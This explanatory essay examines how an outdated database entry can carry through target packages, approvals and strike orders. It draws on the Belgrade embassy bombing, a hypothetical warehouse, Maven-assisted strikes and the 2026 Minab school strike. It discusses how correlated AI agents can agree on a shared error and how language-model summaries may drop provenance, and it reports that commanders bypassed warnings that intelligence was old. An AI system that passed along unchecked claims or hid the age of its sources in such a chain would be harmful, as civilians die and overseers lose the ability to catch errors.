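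Looking more closely at the votes won't reveal a shared error either. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through something they all share, such as a similar way of representing the material. They prove that no statistic of the agents' outputs can then distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, however many agents there are. Only judgements from outside the group can. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since two agents that give incompatible answers can't both be right, but a lack of disagreement is little evidence that the agents are correct.

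None of these studies used targeting data, and the correlations varied by task. The studies also measured errors of judgement on mostly accurate material. If the entry for 12 Canal Street is false, models whose errors of judgement are entirely independent may still all read it correctly and agree on the wrong identification.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the army. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). He dismissed speculation that the attack was deliberate, and the chairman of the House committee that examined the bombing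 said nobody involved had believed the target was the embassy.

The CIA had the directorate's street address but needed coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them from three maps, using a land-navigation technique that gives only approximate positions. None of the maps showed the directorate's building or the embassy's current location. The building the officer picked out was the embassy.

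Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places near the coordinates. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old site, about four miles away, so the searches found no embassy near the target.

A search of current databases would almost certainly have found an embassy if the building was one, so finding nothing would have been strong evidence that it wasn't. But every database had the embassy's old address, so a search would find nothing whether the building was the embassy or the directorate. Finding nothing therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, and searching more databases with the same gap could not change that.

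Another check compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with information an analyst at the US mapping agency had entered in the database. Tenet called this a "circular process" that did not uncover the original error. Three meetings at the CIA also reviewed the target, but nobody presented or questioned the method used to locate it, and the misidentification "took on the mantle of fact". Reviewers at the US European Command and on the Joint Staff saw no warning in the package and assumed the location was accurate.

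Independent evidence of the embassy's location existed. US officials had visited the embassy at its new site, some CIA employees knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases. Nobody consulted the officials or employees about the target. Tenet pointed out that the staff were looking for the directorate and had no particular reason to ask where the embassy was.

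One officer, who did not work on targeting, came close to exposing the mistake. He remembered seeing information that the directorate was a block away from the chosen building. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for training before he could pass it on. On 7 May he learned that the strike was set for that night and called Naples again, but the aircraft were already on their way. Accounts of the call differ, and the people he spoke to said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate directorate target.

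His information came from outside the chain of reviews, so it deserved more weight than another check of the same coordinates. It never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

Tenet considered the outdated databases the critical failure, and said staff would have recognised the mistake if the databases had contained the embassy's correct location. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, put more emphasis on the target folder, which did not include the method the officer had used to find the location. Hamre told the same hearing that the Pentagon would not have carried out the strike on the basis of that folder if it had known the method.

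## How the target package, the approval and the orders come to rest on one entry

Readers of the target folder for the Belgrade strike could not tell how the CIA had found the location, although nearly everything else in the folder depended on that location. Most target packages depend on a few early claims in the same way. If one of those claims is false, many later products become worthless, even though each can still look correct.

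### Seven products of one record

Suppose the database entry for the warehouse at 12 Canal Street now reads simply "rocket store". In fact the warehouse holds grain, and forty people who have lost their homes sleep there. From this one entry, staff or software derive the following:

| Product | Content | If the warehouse holds grain |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Supplies rockets to units north of the city | False |
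| Military value | Destroying it would reduce rocket fire for a week | Void |
| Choice of weapon | Two heavy bombs with delayed fuses, to explode among the rockets | Void, though the bombs would pierce the roof as calculated |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Fewer than one death expected | Void for the warehouse, still sound for the houses next door |
| Legal review | The warehouse is a military objective, and the expected harm is not excessive | Void |
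| Approval request | Strike at 2 a.m., when the street is empty | Void |
| Orders | Coordinates, weapon and time | The coordinates are correct, but there is no valid reason to attack |

In a simple version of the harm estimate, a planner multiplies the number of civilians in each place by the chance that the weapon kills them. Twelve people live next door to the warehouse, each with a 5 percent chance of dying, which gives 0.6 expected deaths. The planner counts no civilians inside the warehouse, because anyone in a rocket store at night is presumably a soldier guarding it. If the bombs would kill 90 percent of the forty people asleep there, the expected deaths are 36.6 in total. The planner's arithmetic is right, so a colleague who repeated it would also get 0.6.

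The lawyer has the same difficulty. A rocket store does contribute to military action, and 0.6 expected deaths may well be acceptable in return for a week with less rocket fire. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, argues that a review by the lawyers who take part in US targeting would not have exposed the error if it started from an outdated classification.

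The conclusion of the Canal Street legal review follows from its premises, but at least one of those premises is false. Checking the package for consistency would not reveal this, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

Much of the package is also true. The roof measurements, the weather forecast and the number of neighbours don't depend on what the warehouse holds, and some may be only hours old. A reviewer who spot-checks a few of these details will find them correct and may trust the rest more.

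### What the approver sees

In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, described its display as "Google Earth for war". White dots on a map carry information such as elevation, coordinates, what is there and whether it is friend or foe.

On such a map, Canal Street would be a dot labelled as a hostile rocket store. The original entry included the possibility that the building held grain, but this was omitted when the package was drafted. The approver therefore sees a finished argument, and seldom sees the alternatives that analysts discarded or the age of the source. An approver can always ask what else the building might be, but nothing in the package prompts them to.

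Careful reading can't make up for missing information. Suppose an officer receives 100 packages, two of which concern the wrong building, and nothing in the text distinguishes those two from the rest. If the officer sends back ten packages for another look, they will include 0.2 of the wrong ones on average, the same as if the ten were picked at random.

Now suppose each package shows the date of the source that identified the building, and that this source is more than five years old in 80 percent of the wrong packages and 20 percent of the right ones. An officer who sends back every package with a source that old catches 1.6 of the two errors on average, but somebody also has to recheck about 20 correct packages.

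A post on Opinio Juris argues that software such as Maven increasingly leaves officers to ratify its output, and that integrated displays make it hard to question where the data came from. The post doesn't measure how often this happens. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* quotes a recommendation that commanders have access to the intelligence behind a strike so that they can question the identification directly. This access would help only if somebody had time to examine the intelligence.

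### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Opinio Juris cites reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. These figures show how quickly the strikes followed one another, not how long anyone spent on each target.

Many people can review targets at once. By Little's law, the number of reviews under way in a steady process equals the rate at which targets arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. At 1,000 targets a day and two hours per review, about 83 reviews would be under way at any moment (1,000 × 2/24). A large military headquarters could perhaps manage that.

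Planners prepare many fixed targets months or years before a war. An officer might have spent a whole day in 2023 on a package that the force used in 2026. Preparing early allows a longer review, but it also leaves more time for the building to change after the review. One approval can cover a list of targets, so the number of targets may not match the number of decisions.

The average can also hide very short reviews. If one commander had to approve all 1,000 targets in a day, worked all 24 hours and spent ten minutes on each of the 50 hardest, the other 950 would get less than a minute each.

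Airwars reports a still faster rate from Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the US mapping agency, who said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. That figure describes the system's capacity, however, and includes targets that the system dismisses. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a concern that approval could become "a mere formality". To test that, outsiders would need logs of when each approver opened a package, which records they looked at and when they decided, but no such logs appear to be public.

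### Withdrawing a false record

On the morning before the strike, somebody visits Canal Street, finds the grain and corrects the entry. This changes one field in one database, but the package, the approval and the orders are separate documents that people or programs wrote earlier, and they still describe a rocket store. To stop the strike, somebody has to find everything that relied on the old entry, withdraw it and alert everyone who holds a copy.

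Computer scientists have worked on part of this problem since the 1970s. In 1979 Jon Doyle published the design of a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each conclusion together with the reasons for believing it. When a reason fails, the program withdraws every conclusion left without valid support, then does the same for whatever relied on those conclusions. If the informant's report is the only support for "rocket store", withdrawing it also withdraws the harm estimate, the legal review and the orders. But if a soldier also photographed rockets in the warehouse last week, the identification stands.

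The program also has to detect circular support. After a strike, an assessment might add "rocket store destroyed" to the database based on the target package. If a later package cites that assessment, the two documents seem to confirm each other, even after the informant's report is gone.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it follows from. An analyst could use these labels to find every current order that holds only if the Canal Street entry is correct.

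PROV, a provenance standard the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives programs a common way to record which file came from which, what process produced it and who was responsible. Software can follow these links backwards from an order to its sources, or forwards from a false entry to the orders that relied on it. PROV only describes the links, so an army would still need software and staff to act on them.

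Each link also has to connect a specific claim to the entry behind it. If the system records only that a package drew on forty files, a minor correction to a terrain map could flag every package in the city, and officers would soon learn to ignore the warnings. If the system links the claim that the warehouse stores rockets to its source entry, a correction to that entry would flag only the packages that make the claim. Language models complicate this, because a model that condenses ten files into a paragraph doesn't automatically record which file supports which sentence. Without the links, an analyst has to search the text for packages that repeat the claim, and a search for "rocket store" would miss a package that says "active depot".

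Orders are the hardest product to withdraw. Software can put a warning on a document in a shared system, but a pilot may already have written the coordinates on a card, or a crew may have loaded them into a missile. The recall has to reach someone who can still stop the attack, and that person has to acknowledge it. Without an acknowledgement, the sender can't tell whether the crew has stopped or never got the message. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target could raise his doubts only by telephone, and he made his last call when the aircraft were already on their way.

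A correction should also lead analysts back to the source. An informant who was wrong about Canal Street may have been wrong about five other buildings, and a detector that mistook one bus for a missile launcher has probably mistaken others. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. A pause would give analysts time to look for other targets with the same fault, but they could find them only if dependency records showed which targets relied on the same source.

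### Can the US military tell which strikes used AI?

The clearest public evidence on this question concerns one death in the US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that began on the night of 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that the military had been using computer vision to find threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, according to his family. The military later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes and sent the family a letter of condolence.

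For their March 2026 investigation, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A military spokesperson answered that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". They then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

Both answers could be true, despite the apparent contradiction Airwars sees between them. Investigators may have found no sign of AI because nobody had recorded whether analysts used it, in which case the lack of any sign is only weak evidence that they didn't. The words "no way of knowing" referred to this strike alone, so the military may have such records for other strikes. Al-Rawi's death may not have involved a misidentification. If the car was the right target, the mistake may have been in the estimate of who was nearby.

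Investigations after a strike don't seem to fill the gap. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, says none examined the technology behind the choice of target. The US mapping agency puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. This could make tracing much easier if the people and programs that reuse those products also copy the disclosure.

According to the Foreign Policy In Focus article, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. A record that it took part in one of them would not show whether a detector picked out the building, a language model summarised the file, or an officer merely looked at the map.

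### The attack at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press when helicopters fired on their vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

Seven years later, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, described Maven's part in the attack. The software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role.

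This sequence of events doesn't establish that Maven made a mistake. If the software reported a vehicle, it was right. The decision to attack also required a judgement that the people inside were a threat, and the published account doesn't explain who made that judgement or on what evidence. Without Maven, the helicopters might never have fired on the men, or somebody might have spotted the vehicle a minute later and made the same judgement.

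The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. If that review covered the commander's reasons, it could settle much of this.

Shabibi's investigation also compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, compared with 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Strikes also became more harmful on average, with civilians reportedly killed or injured in about one in seven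 before Maven and more than one in five afterwards.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the earlier requirement that strikes there meet a standard of near certainty. The looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without Maven. According to the investigation, firm conclusions about AI's role are "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous either.

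### The duty to verify a target

The law of war requires more than a consistent target package. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security treats this duty as customary law, which binds every state.

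What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. Soldiers under fire may have seconds to decide, while planners who have had a building on file for ten years can usually order a new picture. Under the treaty, a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, must also be presumed civilian if there is doubt. That presumption can't protect anyone if whoever drafted the target package left out the doubt.

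Lawyers disagree about how far a commander, who cannot inspect every building, may rely on a record that others made. Just Security describes the US position as a good-faith standard, under which an attack is lawful if the commander reasonably believed the target was military. On a stricter reading, the target must actually be a military objective, so an honest but negligent mistake may reduce the commander's blame without making the attack lawful.

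Even the US standard requires the belief to be reasonable. According to Just Security, US targeting doctrine requires officers to use current data and review all available intelligence, so they may not simply accept a database label. The agency that maintains the database shares responsibility for the result with the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander.

Opinio Juris says that choosing targets from records an armed force knows to be out of date is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident. It cites a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the US target database. In a Sky documentary, the analyst said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts routinely warned senior personnel that records had gone years without review. This is one person's account,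 and Opinio Juris treats it as an allegation.

If it is true, the legal judgment depends largely on whose knowledge counts. Analysts may know that thousands of entries are old while the commander sees one package with no date on it. If only the commander's own belief mattered, poor record-keeping, such as leaving out the date, would make an attack easier to defend in law. Opinio Juris avoids this result by also counting what the commander should have known.

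Criminal liability is narrower. Just Security points out that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent, which an outdated entry would rarely show. US military law also punishes dereliction of duty, and negligence can be enough for that offense.

Speed affects the legal standard too. Opinio Juris warns that if fast operations become normal, people may come to expect less verification before an attack. A force that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day creates the shortage of time it might later use to excuse a missing check. Delay can also lead to deaths, for example when a launcher is about to fire, but a strike on a warehouse can usually wait until the next day.

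### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI that day. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

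Two of the organisations had published their positions in June. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for use in the kill chain. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the United Nations, warns that armed forces are using AI to help choose targets, select the means of attack and judge the risk to civilians. In the Canal Street package, those three decisions all depend on the same entry, so having a person approve each one separately would not expose the error.

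Other proposals would keep the software but set stricter requirements for approval. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asked Congress to require that a human operator approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The Pentagon's existing directive concentrates on autonomous weapons, but an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reads a House proposal as extending oversight to decision-support systems, such as those used to plan strikes on Iran.

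A bill that three House members introduced in July would go further and require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But the old entry for Canal Street might well count as a non-AI source, since it came from a human informant. An army could then comply by checking the target against the record that was wrong. A fresh drone picture of workers unloading grain would be a much better check, even if software had picked it out.

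## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missile was almost certainly American, and unnamed US officials have blamed outdated intelligence. The Pentagon has published no findings, so almost everything the public knows about how the school became a target comes from anonymous sources in press reports. The senators who have written to the Pentagon about the strike rely on the same reports.

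The error seems to have lasted about ten years. At first, nobody in the US military appears to have known that the building had become a school. Later an analyst knew, but the information did not reach the targeting database. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders received warnings shortly before the war that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway.

### 2013 to 2019: the building changes but the record does not

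In 2013 the building stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2015 a wall separated it from the rest of the base, and builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to an analysis of satellite images in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

The school kept some connection with the Guard. In a reconstruction of the attack, AP (2026) describes it as one of more than 30 schools of the same name for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base next door, and others came from the local Baluch minority. Neither the officers' children nor the neighbouring base made the school a lawful target.

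Each entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for this site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff.

Sources disagree about what the military thought the building was. One person told the Post that the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether the missile had hit the school accidentally or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. CNN's sources said the military believed the site was a naval base.

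These accounts imply different first errors. If the entry gave the school's coordinates but called the building a factory or a naval facility, the description was wrong. If the intended target was a depot elsewhere in the compound, someone may have attached a correct description to the wrong building. Most later reporting suggests that the description was outdated. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports a preliminary finding that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

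A fresh look at the site could have exposed the error, because a play area is much more likely at a school than at a factory. A wall alone would not have been enough, since a base might also wall off a workshop. The school was also easy to identify from sources outside the military. Albergotti (2026) reports in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters found it even in Iranian business listings.

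Nobody seems to have compared the record with such sources during these years. A US defence official told the Post that analysts work from large sets of possible targets that go back years, and may not notice or document changes on the ground. Connecting the military's databases would not have helped at this stage, because none of them appears to have had the correct information.

### 2019 to 2026: an analyst's note in a separate tool

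In a letter dated 13 July 2026, 25 senators described press reports about the investigation (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to those reports, as early as 2019 an analyst saw signs that a school had replaced the naval facility at the site, but recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no connection to the authoritative targeting database.

A US official similarly told the AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that word did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs, and the people who developed targets did not know. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting, cites a source who said that another surveillance tool had detected the changes to the site, but that this information did not get into the target database. This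 may be the same episode, with the discovery attributed to software instead of a person.

From 2019, one US system contained a correct description of the building while another contained a false one. An automatic alert could have flagged a target's entry whenever an analyst filed a note about the same coordinates. The target developers would have had to look at the site again, but not to accept the note. But the tools were separate, and apparently nobody copied the note from one to the other manually.

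It is unclear whether anyone who could have changed the entry read the note. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 July that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded", and asked why officials had ignored them. The AP's source said the concern never reached the target developers. If that is right, nobody in that group rejected the warning, and urging them to take analysts more seriously would not have helped. Kaine also asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target.

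The 25 senators added that analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database. According to Kaine, the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. These reviews were probably the best chance to catch the error before war planning began, and the public accounts don't explain why they failed. Reviewers may have reread the old entry without looking at new pictures, so each review added no evidence. Or they may have looked at new pictures and missed the school, or noticed the change and recorded it somewhere else, as the analyst did in 2019.

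Better training in reading satellite pictures would help only if reviewers had looked at a new picture and missed the school. If they never opened one, the review procedure needed changing. If they saw the school but recorded it elsewhere, the databases needed changing.

### Early 2026: warnings that the intelligence was old

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab adds that the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Commanders still approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school.

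CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The two sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The commanders have not publicly given their account, and the Pentagon's published replies neither confirm nor deny the claim. Central Command did not answer The New Arab's request for comment before publication.

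According to CNN's sources, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. An officer who read them would have known that some descriptions on the list were probably wrong, but not which ones. Approving the whole list therefore meant accepting an unknown number of wrong targets.

Planners added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack, according to the Post, and CNN's sources said analysts could not update everything before the war began. The time needed to check every old entry would have depended on how thorough each check was. If each check took two hours, an invented figure, 50 analysts could have checked the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in one 40-hour week. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

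Commanders could also have postponed strikes on the old entries that nobody had rechecked. They may have feared that delay would let Iran move people and weapons out of buildings it expected the United States to attack. That risk could justify an early strike on a known missile base, but it is a weaker reason to strike a building whose current use nobody had confirmed.

If CNN's sources are right, the military had a working alert, and the people who received it could have acted on it. Connecting the 2019 note to the database would have given them a much more specific warning, but they could still have overridden it.

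### Approval and the attack

US forces normally recheck a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. People familiar with the practice told Albergotti that human reviewers check that each target is still legitimate, and can send anything odd for further review by computer vision software that compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had requested such a review for Minab. A reviewer who saw only the current picture and an old description might have noticed nothing odd, and so had no reason to request one.

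Another safeguard is the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office's staff. A current list could have caught the error in 2026, but the cuts do not explain how the record became outdated, since the building had changed years before Congress directed the Pentagon to create the office in 2022. Finding no protected building on an outdated list is little evidence that none is there, as with the search for embassies in Belgrade.

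Lawyers then review a proposed target, and a three-star commander, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive, usually approves it. The Post could not establish who approved this one, and the published accounts don't make clear whether the approver saw the date of the underlying intelligence. Two Israeli officials told the newspaper that the United States had not discussed the target with Israel's army beforehand, although Israeli intelligence had supplied many of the locations on the allies' lists.

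Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of children were probably in the building when news came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Teachers phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Accounts differ on when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said about 10:45, while one father told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the attack began.

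The AP's analysis of satellite images found that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post said it appeared to show a Tomahawk, a long-range US cruise missile, hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A ship's crew fires a Tomahawk at coordinates far out of sight, so it could not have seen the children in the yard. A drone over Minab might have shown them, but public reporting doesn't reveal whether US forces were watching the site.

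### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Early figures came mostly from Iranian state media, while the government had shut down the internet and was keeping most foreign journalists out. Counting was also harder because doctors and families could not recognise some remains.

In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, the Post cited Iranian state media's figure of at least 175, and *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story carried by KSL, gave 182. Airwars later spent months identifying victims from open sources. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article of 26 November, gives the lowest of these totals, 165.

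| Count | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor, November | 156 | 120 |
| Opinio Juris, July | At least 157 | 120 |
| Airwars, in AP, July | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Senators' letter, U.S. Senate, July | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen, July | 182 | 168 |

Much of the disagreement concerns the number of children. The AP reports that Iranian state media soon gave a death toll of 168, while CNN, also citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Someone may have mistaken a total of 168 for the number of children, which could explain some of the gap, but no source confirms this.

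Airwars identified 157 of the dead, which gives the firmest minimum for the death toll. The identified dead were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents who also lost at least one child. Airwars puts the number of injured at 95 to 111.

### The dispute over the role of AI

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people and old data. They said the compound was probably a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, on a list the United States had built over decades. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite pictures, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They also said AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was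 involved, because the site had probably been on a list already.

Other reports describe a larger role for software in choosing targets. According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and issued precise coordinates while planners prepared for the war. Combining Maven with Claude turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Arms Control Association, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its highest-priority targets and to help choose weapons.

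Both accounts can be true, because a program can "suggest" a building by finding a 15-year-old database entry and moving it up a list. In that case, people would have created the false description and software would have helped turn it into a strike. Alternatively, planners may have taken the Minab compound straight from an old war plan and used Maven only to display it on a map.

The reports about Maven's general use don't establish which of these happened. Even if Claude suggested 1,000 targets, the school may not have been one of them. No public evidence appears to show that a language model misidentified the school, left the age of the intelligence out of a summary, or passed a false claim to another agent. Minab shows that an outdated record can go uncorrected until a strike, but it is not a proven case of the failures found in the experiments with language-model agents.

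The reporting that blames humans doesn't rule out that AI contributed. In mid-March, before investigators submitted their findings in April, Albergotti called the early speculation about AI wrong. According to Futurism's summary of the New York Times, investigators were still examining whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that the strike was "human error" whatever the investigation found. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, since people approve the targets, but software may still have affected what those people saw.

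Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. That depends on what information the software is given. A model might well have identified the school if it had recent pictures or internet access, but with only the database entry it would have had no evidence that the building wasn't military.

The effect of speed is harder to assess. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Post that, given the operation's speed and scale, older targets may not have been rechecked. If software let people prepare more targets than they could review, it may have contributed to the strike even if it made no mistakes. But if software saves analysts time, commanders can have them use that time to check targets.

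Eight months after Albergotti's report, O'Connor wrote that media reports citing US officials had attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. O'Connor gives no details of that over-reliance, and also reports that former officials think the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis thinks AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors.

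To determine what software contributed, investigators would need to know which programs opened the school's entry, what text or ranking they produced, and whether the approver's screen showed the warning about old intelligence. Lawfare argues that AI's presence in the targeting chain is not the real problem. That may be right for assigning blame, but an army still needs to know where the warning disappeared or who dismissed it to prevent a repetition.

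### The investigation

According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. A US Senate press release credits Reuters with first reporting, in early March, that investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike.

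Leaders did not order the usual third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant satellite pictures and other intelligence. It had still not begun in early July. One of CNN's sources said this stage could have run at the same time as the investigation. But a US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the case needed someone independent of the agencies involved in the strike.

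One source also suggested a political motive, saying senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The official's explanation is plausible too, since the DIA supplied the data in question and would have been reviewing its own work.

A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, which Central Command kept. The US official told CNN that the delay occurred because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted the interview material to a handful of officers, although it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran avoid similar mistakes. The findings were immediately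 useful to those commanders if other entries had become outdated in the same way.

In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that 13,629 munitions had led to one active civilian casualty investigation, according to The Intercept (2026). The number of investigations does not reliably indicate the number of errors, because it also depends on how many people look for them, and Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

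Congress has tried several ways to obtain the report. In June, WOKV carried an AP story about a Senate defence bill that would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over its unredacted investigation. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. The 25 senators asked for the full report, an unclassified version, a briefing and a plan to prevent a repeat, all by 20 July. Kaine set a deadline of 14 August for answers to his own questions.

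Trump has not accepted that the United States was responsible. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Hegseth said the Pentagon would release the report when the time was right. After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

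In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a small outlet's account of a Bloomberg story, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report's release before the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings, and it appears not to have done so by early December.

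## Where a single early error could be caught

The entry for the school in Minab apparently passed several reviews, so another review of the same kind would probably not have helped. A check works only if the checker can see evidence of the error and somebody still has time to act on it. Both conditions are usually easier to meet early, but an early check can't catch a record that becomes false later.

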